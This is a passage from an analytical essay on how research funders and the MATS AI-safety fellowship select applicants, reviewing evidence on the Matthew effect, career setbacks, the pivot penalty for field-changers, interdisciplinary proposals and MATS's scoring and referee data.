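The comparison is also less rigorous than the Dutch one because most of the programmes have no strict cut-off. A panel discusses the scores and then decides. Traag and colleagues therefore had to estimate each cut-off, and then used the five funded and five unfunded applications nearest to it. A panel may have a reason for passing over a higher-scoring applicant, and the next panel may reject that applicant for the same reason.

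To learn about the other applicants, the study used a statistical model in which each applicant has an unobserved "quality" that affects her citations, her review scores and how soon she applies again. The model estimates how much winning a grant changes each of these. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a win and 29% after a loss. The estimated effect of winning on later review scores was slightly negative, but its direction changed with the funder and the model's assumptions.

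This counts against the idea that reviewers' favouritism drove the Matthew effect. If it had, earlier winners should have received better scores than equally good losers, and they didn't. The gap arose when people decided whether to apply. Hiding past grants from reviewers might therefore change very little, while encouraging applicants who narrowly missed out to reapply might change a good deal. In RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, Traag recommends that funders tell applicants how close they came and encourage the highly ranked ones to try again. MATS already tells its candidates something similar about reapplying.

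I would not take this as clearing track-record criteria, though.

The model estimates quality from citations and review scores, so if reviewers generally favour people with long, well-cited records, it counts that preference as recognition of quality. It can detect only a bonus for having won the earlier grant. Experiments that hide or change authors' names test for favouritism more directly.

Expectations about reviewers can also affect who applies. Someone who thinks a panel will hold her lack of a previous grant against her may decide not to spend weeks on a proposal. The criterion has then kept her out, but review scores won't reflect this because she never applied.

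Results varied more between funders than RoRI's announcement of a Matthew effect "across all funders and countries" implies. At the Austrian fund, 23% of all early losers won later grants, compared with 16% of all early winners. At Canada's main health research funder, narrow losers did better than narrow winners, by 50% to 38%, perhaps because the funder offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who miss out. In Luxembourg, where the funder encourages follow-up applications, narrow winners did better, by 46% to 14%. Most of the other gaps between narrow winners and narrow losers at single funders could easily be due to chance.

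Traag and colleagues could follow each applicant only within one funder, so their data don't distinguish rejected applicants who found money elsewhere from those who gave up. They may therefore have overestimated the effect. Even so, the gap they found between applicants just above and just below the funding line is much smaller than the 16 points in the Netherlands. The reason isn't clear, but the Dutch grant may matter more to a career than most of the other grants.

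The newest evidence comes from the UK. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 people who reached the final panel for the Medical Research Council's early-career awards between 2006 and 2016. They had no cut-off to work with, so they weighted winners and losers to match on age, institution, publications, earlier income and other characteristics. Winners went on to raise more research money but, overall, didn't publish more or collect more citations. (Women who won were an exception, and collected more citations than women who lost.)

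Weighting can't adjust for anything the panel saw that isn't in the dataset. Stavropoulou and Viney also left out 45 rejected applicants who had won a similar award from another funder. That removes some of the most successful people from the rejected group and probably makes the income gap look bigger than it was.

In their figures on who won in the first place, applicants who already had some research funding had about twice the odds of winning, after adjusting for other characteristics. Those who had applied to the schemes before had nearly twice the odds. Publication and citation counts made no detectable difference among applicants who reached the final panel, perhaps because earlier stages had already removed those with weak records. Previously funded applicants may have real strengths that publication counts miss, but panels may also treat another funder's decision as a reason for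 their own. Younger applicants did better than older ones, however.

### Does an early rejection make people stronger?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examined whether losing a grant harms a scientist's later career, and its result was unexpected. The study compared junior scientists who had just missed the funding line for an NIH R01 with those who had just cleared it. They had applied between 1990 and 2005 for the research grant, which was worth $1.3 million over five years on average.

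Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points. But among the losers who stayed, 16.1% of papers over the next five years were in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The losers who stayed also published about as many papers as the winners, despite having less NIH money at first.

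The rejected scientists who stayed in research may have done better than the funded ones because rejection taught them something or made them work harder. Rejection may instead have driven out the weaker scientists, which would raise the average quality of those who remained. Wang and colleagues tested this second explanation by removing funded scientists with poor later results until both groups had the same dropout rate, and the rejected scientists still did better. The scientists who stayed had also looked similar in both groups before the funding decision.

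Traag and colleagues think this test is too weak, and a made-up example shows why. In a group of 100 narrow winners and a group of 100 narrow losers, half the people have a hit rate of 20% and half have a hit rate of 10%, whatever the funder decides. Sixty winners apply again, split evenly between the two rates, so their average is 15%. Only 40 losers apply again, and all of them have a hit rate of 20%. The losers who reapply therefore look better than the winners who reapply, even though rejection didn't raise anyone's hit rate.

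Removing 20 of the weaker winners to even up the numbers leaves 40, who average 17.5%. That is still below the losers' average, because only 30 of the winners who reapplied were strong to begin with. Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when researchers look only at people who reached a later stage (here, applying again), and reaching that stage depends on both the supposed cause and the outcome.

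The replication data fit this explanation fairly well. Among people near the line who applied again, early losers' papers from the years between the two applications had 6.35 times their field's average citations, and early winners' papers had 3.90 times. The difference disappeared when Traag and colleagues also included people near the line who had not applied again. It also disappeared at every funder when they looked at ten years instead of five. One reviewer, whose comments eLife published with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, noted that the effect seemed to come from the Austrian fund alone.

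So selection bias is probably the better explanation for these six funders. The NIH result could still be real, since Traag and colleagues didn't reanalyse it and used average citations, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly used hit papers. The dispute matters less to a selector than it might seem, because neither team found that narrow losers later did clearly worse research than narrow winners. A selector can therefore learn very little about how good a researcher is from a grant she barely won or barely missed.

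### When a star scientist dies

Established researchers can also affect who enters a field just by being there. In 2003 the economists Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin made a bet after a talk by a renowned scientist. Azoulay thought the speaker must raise the standard of everyone around him, while Graff Zivin suspected that he took up most of the money and attention. They write in the online magazine ProMarket that they were both right.

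*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied fields that had suddenly lost a leading figure. It identified 12,935 elite life scientists, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used an algorithm to group papers by topic into narrow subfields around each scientist's recent work, and compared 3,076 subfields that had lost their leading scientist with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

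After a star scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. The total barely changed, but non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations, and no more that ranked in the bottom quarter.

Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Their success is striking because researchers who move away from their earlier topics usually lose citations.

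The stars' power over grants and journals probably doesn't explain why these people had stayed out. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal. Leaving those six out hardly changed the results. The size of the increase depended much more on how eminent the star had been. Outside papers rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited half, compared with 4% for the rest, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a dominant figure had deterred outsiders.

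In ProMarket, Azoulay and Graff Zivin say they can rule out the idea that stars used their influence to limit entry. The 2019 paper is more cautious, because a star's collaborators could still limit entry after her death. Among the most eminent stars, papers by outsiders rose by about 14% after the star's death where few or none of her collaborators had sat on NIH grant panels, but showed no detectable rise where more of them had. These are correlations, some of them imprecise, but they are consistent with gatekeeping by surviving collaborators as well as deterrence by the star herself.

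A funder can't easily fix deterrence by changing how it scores applications, because the people it wants to reach never apply. It's also hard to say how much science loses, because the outsiders didn't publish more in total after a star's death. They moved effort from other subfields, and nobody knows what they would have found had they stayed.

Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because gatekeeping may do some good when a field is new. It can give researchers shared assumptions and methods to build on, and the hope of leading a field may encourage people to take the risk of starting one. AI alignment is much closer to that stage than most of the biomedical subfields they studied, so their results are weaker evidence about alignment.

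## Are researchers from other disciplines judged more harshly?

Researchers who change fields usually get fewer citations for the new work, and interdisciplinary proposals win funding less often. Neither fact shows unfair treatment. An economist's first alignment paper may do badly because she doesn't know the field yet, because readers overlook a name they don't recognise, or both.

Two comparisons can help distinguish weak work from unfair judgement. One is to give the same proposal to different reviewers, so that its quality can't explain why their scores differ. The other is to look at results that the field's members don't control, such as whether an inventor uses the work.

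### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, measured how far researchers move by looking at what they cite. For each new paper they counted the references to each journal, and compared those counts with the ones from the author's papers over the previous three years. They call the size of the move a pivot:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

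Here, a is the list of journal counts for the new paper and b is the list for the earlier papers. The pivot is 0 if the new paper draws on the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common.

Say the economist's recent papers cited one economics journal 80 times and another 60 times. Her first alignment paper cites the first of these 30 times and a machine learning journal 40 times. The fraction is (80 × 30) / (100 × 50), or 0.48, so her pivot is 0.52. This is a smaller move than that of the median paper in 2020, which scored 0.60, leaving out research on COVID-19.

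Nature published the study in 2025. The final version covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents, where they used technology codes instead of journals, the share fell from 8.0% to 3.8%. The penalty appeared in 93% of the 154 scientific fields they examined, and it has grown over five decades.

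The penalty might arise because weaker researchers pivot more. To check, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher. Papers with the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be high-impact, and those with the largest were 1.8 points less likely. The gap is 3.9 points, against 5.2 in the raw figures, so about three quarters of the penalty remains when comparing papers by the same person.

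Hill and colleagues found that large pivots were even scarcer among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers than among the top 5%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distant moves failed often but occasionally succeeded spectacularly. It also seems to conflict with the success of outsiders after a star scientist's death and in open contests. But those outsiders chose a particular opening, whereas Hill and colleagues averaged over everyone who strayed from their usual journals for whatever reason.

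People may also move because their old line of work is no longer productive, which would make moving look worse than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers didn't choose. Some scientists had to change direction after earlier findings in their area turned out to be wrong, and many others took up COVID-19 in 2020. The median COVID-19 paper had a pivot of 0.82. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that the comparison covered 83,000 COVID-19 papers and 2.63 million others. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but the further the researchers had moved, the less impact their papers had. In 2020 nobody had a long record on COVID-19 itself, though virologists and epidemiologists had one in closely related fields.

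### Weaker work or less recognition?

A selector could conclude from this evidence that people do worse when they move to a distant field, and so favour applicants whose experience is closer to AI safety. A sceptic would answer that citations depend partly on reputation. If readers cite the names they know, a newcomer's citation count understates the quality of her work, and a selector who relies on that count will undervalue her work too.

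Both accounts predict fewer citations after a move, but they differ on what should happen when the audience stays the same. Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal and found the penalty about 28% less steep. That is a rough estimate of how much of the penalty comes from reputation with a particular audience. It may be too low, because a journal's readers can know someone for one topic and ignore her work on another.

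Audiences outside academia also responded less to work that came from a large pivot. Patents cited papers with the largest pivots 43% less often than papers with the smallest. Hill and colleagues also estimated the market value of patents from how a company's share price moved when each patent was issued, and found it was 29% lower for the largest pivots. Inventors and investors have little reason to protect an academic field from outsiders. These measures are imperfect, though, because inventors may find papers through other people's citations, and a company may be badly placed to exploit a patent outside its usual business.

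Loss of reputation probably doesn't explain most of the penalty for moving. Researchers at the very start of their careers have little reputation to lose, but their penalty was still large and only slightly smaller than that of older researchers.

Hill and colleagues also looked at which sources each paper combined. Earlier research had found that the most cited papers mostly combine sources in familiar ways and add a few unusual combinations. Papers with large pivots had many unusual combinations and few familiar ones. Researchers making these pivots seem to have brought new ideas without knowing the field well enough to make full use of them. That fits the view that the work is weaker, though a field's members may also mark down a paper for omitting the usual references when its argument didn't need them.

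Most of the penalty seems to come from the real difficulty of doing good work in an unfamiliar field, and a smaller part from reputation. Selectors therefore have some reason to discount experience in distant fields, and also to distrust citation counts when judging someone who has recently changed fields.

### Does the penalty last?

One evaluator assessed the working paper for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised its data and breadth but thought it had under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want might explain the result, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field. Hill and colleagues answer that last point well, because they repeated the analysis with broader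 field codes and the penalty remained. They also tried counting citations over different periods.

The objection about timing is harder to answer. The main measure compares a paper only with the author's previous three years of work, so the economist's pivots will shrink as she keeps writing about alignment. By her fifth year she will count as a specialist who stays in her field, and any success she has will be counted as a benefit of staying. Hill and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they compared each paper with all of the author's earlier work, so the penalty probably isn't limited to the first paper or two. But a funder can't learn from either measure how good her tenth alignment paper would be, and that should matter more than the first when a fellowship is meant to start a career.

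Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially". He suggested that institutions pair people who move with established scholars in the new field, as MATS already does. This would supply the grounding that newcomers' papers tend to lack.

Grant records from the UK's seven research councils give some reason to think that people who cross disciplines catch up. Some researchers won money from at least two councils between 2006 and 2018, which usually means that they worked in two quite different areas. One analysis compared 958 of them with similar researchers funded by only one council. The two groups wrote about the same number of papers, but those funded by two or more councils received fewer citations over five years. But among 709 pairs with similar records up to 2010, the researchers who crossed between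 councils won more grants and more money from 2011 to 2018.

That is encouraging but far from proof. The records contain only successful applications, so these researchers may have won more by applying more, and they had more places to apply. Nearly all the lead researchers held permanent posts, so anyone who crossed disciplines early and then dropped out is missing. Winning more grants also doesn't show that their research was better, particularly if past grants help people win later ones.

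### Proposals that span disciplines

Selectors have to judge a plan before there is any work to cite. The largest study of how interdisciplinary proposals fare is *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), which examined all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants choose from 1,238 field codes and assign a percentage to each code they choose. Bromham and colleagues, who are biologists, converted these percentages into an interdisciplinarity score from 0 to 1, using a formula that ecologists use for biodiversity. A project split evenly between biology and art scores higher than one that combines biochemistry and genetics.

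The higher a proposal's interdisciplinarity score, the less likely it was to be funded. On the fitted line, the chance of funding falls from about 20.5% for a project in a single field to about 14.7% for one with the highest possible score. The pattern held in nearly every field, and after adjustment for the applicants' institution and the number of investigators. Most projects based in fields with low success rates did worse when they had a partner in a more successful field. They should have done better if the pattern were just an average of easy and hard fields.

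Bromham and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Panels may understand only part of an interdisciplinary project, but such projects may also be less focused, and their teams have to spend time learning to understand one another. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer puts more weight on the reviewers, who may be poorly equipped to judge how a project plans to combine disciplines. She argues that such proposals may need a different kind of review. That is plausible, but the Australian data don't show how good the rejected projects would have been.

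An interdisciplinary proposal is also different from a proposal by someone entering from another discipline. Two established researchers from neighbouring fields can write an interdisciplinary proposal together, while an economist who has moved completely into alignment might propose something that any alignment researcher could have written.

### Giving the same proposal to different reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) came closer to separating the proposal's effect on its score from the reviewer's. They helped run a real competition at a US medical school for ideas about endocrine disease, which drew 150 short, single-author proposals. They recruited 142 faculty members as reviewers, only some of whom worked on the disease. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without seeing who wrote them,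 so about 14 people with very different expertise read each proposal.

Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. The closest reviewers scored about one point lower than the most distant ones, and because reviewers were assigned at random, this is a causal effect. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's problems. The rankings depended heavily on who reviewed the proposals. Using only the closest expert's score would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150.

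This should help the economist, because alignment reviewers should notice fewer faults in her proposal if it lies further from their own work than an incumbent's does. But the reviewers studied were all medical researchers, so it's unclear whether the effect extends to a gap as wide as the one between economics and machine learning.

The result also seems to conflict with Danielle Li's finding that NIH panels favour applicants whose work is close to their own. One difference is that NIH panels know who the applicants are. Perhaps reviewers judge familiar ideas harshly but favour people they know. If so, familiarity would disadvantage newcomers mainly where reviewers can see names. Boudreau and colleagues mention other differences too, such as the open discussion in NIH committees.

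Boudreau and colleagues also found a separate penalty for novelty, measured by how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised the score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. This finding is less secure, because nobody can assign novelty at random. They analyzed 689 pairs of reviewers and proposals and adjusted for topic and for the author's publications and citations, but they concede that very novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

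Reviewers didn't disagree more about novel ideas than about others. More disagreement might be expected if novel ideas are a gamble, with some reviewers seeing a breakthrough and others a waste of money. Boudreau and colleagues wonder whether reviewers can see the potential of such ideas at all.

Hiding names can't remove this penalty, because the reviewers never saw any. It also affects incumbents with strange ideas, but entrants are probably more exposed, since Hill and colleagues found that people who move far from their earlier work tend to combine sources in unusual ways.

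### Do panels keep out strong outsiders on purpose?

In Italy, academics must qualify in a particular discipline through a national scheme before a public university can appoint them to a senior post. A panel of five full professors decides, and four have to agree. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) studied 55,497 applications from the first round, in 2012. It measured each candidate's record by the standing of the journals they had published in, and their fit with the discipline by the share of their papers in journals where its senior professors publish.

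| Candidate's record | Chance of qualifying, poor match | Chance of qualifying, good match | Relative penalty for poor match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 21% | 31% | 32% |
| Stronger | 38% | 75% | 49% |

These estimates are for candidates who are otherwise alike. The penalty was larger for outsiders with stronger records. Fini and colleagues reason that it should have been smaller if panels marked outsiders down only because they doubted their ability. They conclude that panels were guarding the discipline's boundaries, because a highly successful outsider has the standing to change the discipline. One panel member worried that a multidisciplinary candidate might be "a jack of all trades with no proper research profile".

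The table doesn't quite prove this, because the fair selector in the earlier model could produce the same numbers. She doubts that outside skills transfer, so she rewards a strong record in the discipline far more than one from elsewhere. The gap then widens as records improve, even though she doesn't want to keep anyone out.

Fini and colleagues also found that in small disciplines the penalty rose more steeply with a candidate's record, but this effect disappeared when they estimated it together with the other effects. The steeper rise also appeared in disciplines that share few journals with others. Those disciplines may have a stronger sense of identity, or outside skills may transfer less well to them.

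Their result about the panels is harder to explain as fair judgement. The penalty rose more steeply when panel members were more typical of their discipline, and Italy drew four of the five members by lot from the eligible professors. How typical a panel was therefore depended partly on chance, which had nothing to do with the candidates' ability. It also depended on the size of the discipline, because a few professors represent a small discipline more fully than a large one. So some deliberate or half-deliberate gatekeeping is likely, on top of reasonable doubts about whether skills transfer.

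After adjusting for candidates' records and other characteristics, the odds of qualifying were about 4.4 times as high for those who already had a faculty post in the discipline as for those with no Italian faculty post. The odds were only about 16% higher for those with a faculty post in a different discipline.

Fini and colleagues expect this kind of gatekeeping when evaluators control membership of a group, and less of it when they only need someone to do a job. A committee deciding what counts as alignment research, and so who gets the field's money, is closer to the first case, while a MATS mentor choosing a fellow for a particular project is closer to the second.

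### How large should the discount be?

Even a selector who attributes the pivot penalty entirely to weaker work shouldn't use it to rule people out. Within a researcher's own papers, the largest pivots lower the chance of a high-impact paper by 1.8 percentage points from an average of about 5%, a drop of roughly 36%. If everyone lost the same proportion, someone whose papers are normally high-impact 15% of the time would still reach about 9.6% after the largest pivot the measure allows. That is above the 7.4% for papers whose authors hardly moved.

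An average economist would do worse than an average incumbent on these figures, and a funder would be right to prefer the incumbent, though an outstanding economist could still do better than most incumbents.

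## What does selection data from the MATS fellowship show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from outside AI safety, including medical grants and Italian professorships. The most detailed evidence on selection within AI safety is MATS (2026), a set of 31 short statistical analyses of the fellowship's applicants and fellows. It covers five cohorts, from 6.0 to 10.0 (summer 2026), and includes mentors' ratings of their fellows for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0.

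The analysis is unsigned, dated 10 May 2026, and hosted on a website other than MATS's own. It very probably came from inside MATS, because it draws on application files and private ratings. It also credits some of the work to "Sanyu", the first name of the programme manager who, according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* page, runs the application process. MATS's public page gives the same size for the summer 2026 cohort (120 fellows and 100 mentors) and describes a similar multi-stage process, but it includes none of the results, so the unsigned analysis is the only source for them.

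The analysis is also a rough working document. The method notes to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model probably did much of the work. In several places the commentary contradicts the table next to it, and the tables are more reliable.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

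Before summer 2026, streams had reviewed their own applicants, with some central review added for cohort 9.0. Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a fully central review before the streams saw anyone. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
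| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, interview or other follow-up from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people on the ranked lists went on a waitlist. Most of the analyses count a place on a ranked list as success, because the number of offers depends on how many fellows MATS can house and pay.

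The largest cut came after the first screen and before any stream reviewed the applications. A language model graded each application against a rubric, and the score largely decided who went forward. This step removed 1,187 people, or 60% of those still in the running. A newcomer therefore has to pass this step before she can try to persuade a mentor.

Streams ranked 8.7% of applicants who chose the empirical track, which mostly involves experiments on AI models, and 10.9% of those who chose theory. The higher rate for theory is mildly encouraging for mathematicians, but applicants could choose several tracks, and many may have chosen both of these.

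### How the score treats experience from another field

For the empirical track the score is

score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

where R is the mark for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. Half of T comes from machine learning engineering, 30% from other software engineering and 20% from mathematics. The multiplier m depends on how closely the applicant's experience matches the streams she wants to join. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

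Suppose the marks are out of ten, and an applicant gets 8 for research, 7 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. With direct experience she scores 4.0 + 2.45 + 1.05 = 7.5. With distant experience her research mark counts as 4.8, and she scores 2.4 + 2.45 + 1.05 = 5.9. With adjacent experience she scores 6.9.

She can't make up the difference with higher scores for technical execution and soft skills. Even with tens for both, she would score 7.4 with distant experience, below the 7.5 she gets with direct experience and sevens for both. A ten for research in a distant field counts as much as a six for research in the right field.

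MATS uses a scale from 0 to 4, on which a distant applicant with a research mark of 3 loses 0.6 points. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, empirical applicants who reached the streams averaged 2.46 and those who didn't averaged 1.78. The discount is nearly as large as that 0.68-point gap.

Because the discount is a proportion of the research mark, it takes the most points from people with the strongest records elsewhere and few from beginners, who have little research to discount. The Italian panels' penalty followed the same pattern. Both could reflect honest doubt about whether skills transfer.

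MATS (2026) told prospective applicants in January that machine learning experience was "helpful but not required", and that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies. This is compatible with the formula, which discounts distant experience but excludes no one. Whether experience counts as distant or adjacent also depends on the stream. Our economist's might be distant for a stream that studies the inner workings of language models but adjacent for one on bargaining between AI agents.

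### Is the discount the right size?

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calls the multipliers "essentially optimal", based on a test of how well the score predicted which applicants the streams ranked. None of the alternative multipliers tested for adjacent and distant experience improved the AUC by more than 0.01.

This test can't show that the discount picks better researchers. If mentors prefer people from their own area, a score that marks down everyone else will predict their choices well, whether or not the preference is wise. The test also covered only multipliers between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, which leaves out milder discounts such as 0.85 and a multiplier of 1.0, which would mean no discount.

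Another problem is that the 480 people in the sample, 65 of whom made a ranked list, had already reached the streams. The sample therefore left out most applicants whom the discount had pushed below the cutoff, and the distant applicants who remained had probably done unusually well on something else.

Some discount is reasonable, since Hill and colleagues found that a researcher's most distant moves cut her chance of a high-impact paper by roughly 36%. MATS takes a similar 40% off an applicant's mark, but the mark then has to clear a cutoff, so the discount can reduce the applicant's chance of getting in by far more than 40%.

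In the same analysis, MATS looked for the weights that would best match the streams' choices. Mathematics would rise from 7% of the total score to 23%, and machine learning engineering would fall from 17.5% to zero. These weights raised the AUC modestly, from 0.67 to 0.71, and some of that gain is illusory because MATS fitted and tested them on the same people. If the result is real, the formula has given too little weight to mathematics, the skill that mathematicians and physicists are most likely to bring.

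### How closely do mentors follow the score?

Across all empirical applicants, the score predicted who made a ranked list with an AUC of 0.82. That figure is inflated because almost nobody below the cutoff could make a list. Among applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68, which MATS treats as the more accurate measure.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 of these people into ten groups by score. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest group, 7% of the second, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. These rates contradict the commentary, which describes a "strong floor" below which streams almost never rank anyone and recommends rejecting everyone under about the 30th or 40th percentile. The lowest four groups contained about 33 of the 130 people ranked, so the higher cutoff would have removed about a quarter of the applicants mentors wanted.

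Some of those low scorers may have come in through special routes that bypassed the score. If so, the mentors still wanted them. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* points the same way. Streams ranked 18.2% of applicants who had a below-average score but did well on at least two other measures, such as the coding test. They ranked 16.5% of those with an above-average score and at most one other good result. ("Average" here means the median.)

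### Referees

Applicants could name up to two referees, and MATS used a language model to sort the referees by where they worked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares summer 2026 applicants who had each kind of referee with those who didn't. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* makes the same comparison using mentors' ratings, on a scale up to 10, of 86 fellows in cohort 9.0.

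| Referee's background | Ranked by a stream, with / without | Mentor rating, with / without | Fellows with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% / 7.2% | 7.65 / 7.31 | 32 |
| AI or machine learning academic | 11.3% / 7.1% | 7.18 / 7.67 | 40 |
| Academic in another science or engineering field | 9.7% / 8.3% | 7.90 / 7.38 | 9 |
| Academic in social science, humanities or policy | 10.3% / 8.4% | 7.44 / 7.44 | 10 |
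| AI or machine learning industry | 10.2% / 8.3% | 7.19 / 7.52 | 21 |
| Other industry | 4.4% / 9.2% | 7.15 / 7.46 | 5 |

Applicants with a referee inside AI safety were much more likely to be selected. The 7.2% rate for those without one includes 412 people with no categorised referee, only three of whom made a ranked list. Many of the 412 had dropped out or failed before MATS collected references. Excluding all 412 narrows the gap slightly, to 19.6% against 8.9%.

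On the same basis, streams ranked 10.4% of everyone with at least one referee. Applicants with a referee from the social sciences or another science were ranked at about the same rate, so having a referee from outside AI safety didn't seem to hurt. Those with a referee at an AI safety organisation were about twice as likely as usual to be ranked. Stream reviewers could read the references, but these figures don't show that the references influenced them. People who know somebody at an AI safety organisation have often worked there, and may simply be better prepared.

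The ratings give much less reason to prefer insiders. Fellows with an AI safety referee were rated 0.34 points higher than those without one, but for 59 of the fellows, knowing about the referee added nothing to the prediction from central review scores. Fellows with a referee from another science were rated highest, and those with an AI or machine learning academic as a referee were rated below the rest.

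These differences could be due to chance. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the middle half of ratings in cohort 9.0 ran from 6.75 to 8.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1. On that basis, the nine fellows with a referee from another science had an advantage of about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The gap for AI and machine learning academics is about two standard errors, but MATS compared seven kinds of referee, and there is about a 30% chance that at least one of seven comparisons would show a gap that large by luck.

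Selection could also have produced both differences. Mentors might readily accept people whom a machine learning professor recommends, but accept a physicist only when her other work is outstanding. The physicists who get in would then look better, even if the average physicist who applied was not.

Even so, MATS recommends showing stream reviewers more prominently whether an applicant has an AI safety referee, calling this the easiest possible way to tell whether "this person [is] in the field". That would give more weight to a field-specific record based on evidence about selection, but the evidence about performance doesn't support doing so.

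### A test that predicted admission and nothing else

MATS had already found a measure that worked this way: CodeSignal, a commercial coding test it gave to applicants in three cohorts. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with admission decisions and with mentors' ratings.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor ratings | Fellows rated |
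|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with good coding scores got into MATS more often, which isn't surprising, since reviewers took the scores into account. But mentors didn't rate fellows with good scores higher afterwards.

Range restriction probably explains only part of the weak correlation among fellows. If the test had correlated with performance at 0.3 across all applicants, then by the formula given earlier, the spread of scores among fellows would have to be about a sixth of the spread among applicants for the correlation to fall to 0.05. An AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 suggests a less severe restriction. However, the formula assumes that MATS selected on the test alone. The correlation would fall further if MATS admitted weak coders only when they had some other great strength.

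This result shows how a programme can rely for several cohorts on a measure that seems to work, because the people who pass it are the people who get in. It doesn't count against track records themselves, since a coding test isn't a track record. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

### How much of performance can an application predict?

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education, skills and reviewers' marks in one model per cohort. The models explained 8% of the variation (R²) in mentors' ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The summary of the whole analysis reports this as "at most ~25%", but the figures for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 are higher.

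The raw figures overstate how much the models explain, though. With nine features and 55 people, a model would explain about 17% of the variation in pure noise by fitting chance patterns. The method notes suggest that MATS used five features for cohort 7.0 and nine for the later two. If so, the standard correction reduces the three figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%, and the 25% ceiling is roughly right after all.

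An R² of 0.12 to 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 to 0.48, much higher than the 0.09 between NIH review scores and later output. But the samples are tiny, and no feature predicted well in all three cohorts. MATS concludes that applications can help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest applicants is largely guesswork.

Much of the models' predictive power came from human judgement. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four marks from the central review (research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation) accounted for 16% to 18% of the variation in ratings. Counts of the skills a language model extracted from the same people's CVs accounted for about 5% to 6%, or close to zero after the same correction. The comparison is unfair to the new system, because the full rubric does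 more than count skills, and nobody had run it on the older applications.

When MATS ran these analyses, no mentor had yet rated a summer 2026 fellow, so nobody knew whether the score that removed 1,187 people predicted performance. The closest check was a five-hour engineering test set by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the two scores among 87 people. Because all of them had already passed several stages of selection, the true correlation could be a good deal higher, but the result is hardly reassuring.

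### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. People already in the field are likely to have more of the last two. A chemist who is excellent at experiments could lose marks for not having read the AI safety literature, so the ratings may understate how well newcomers do research.

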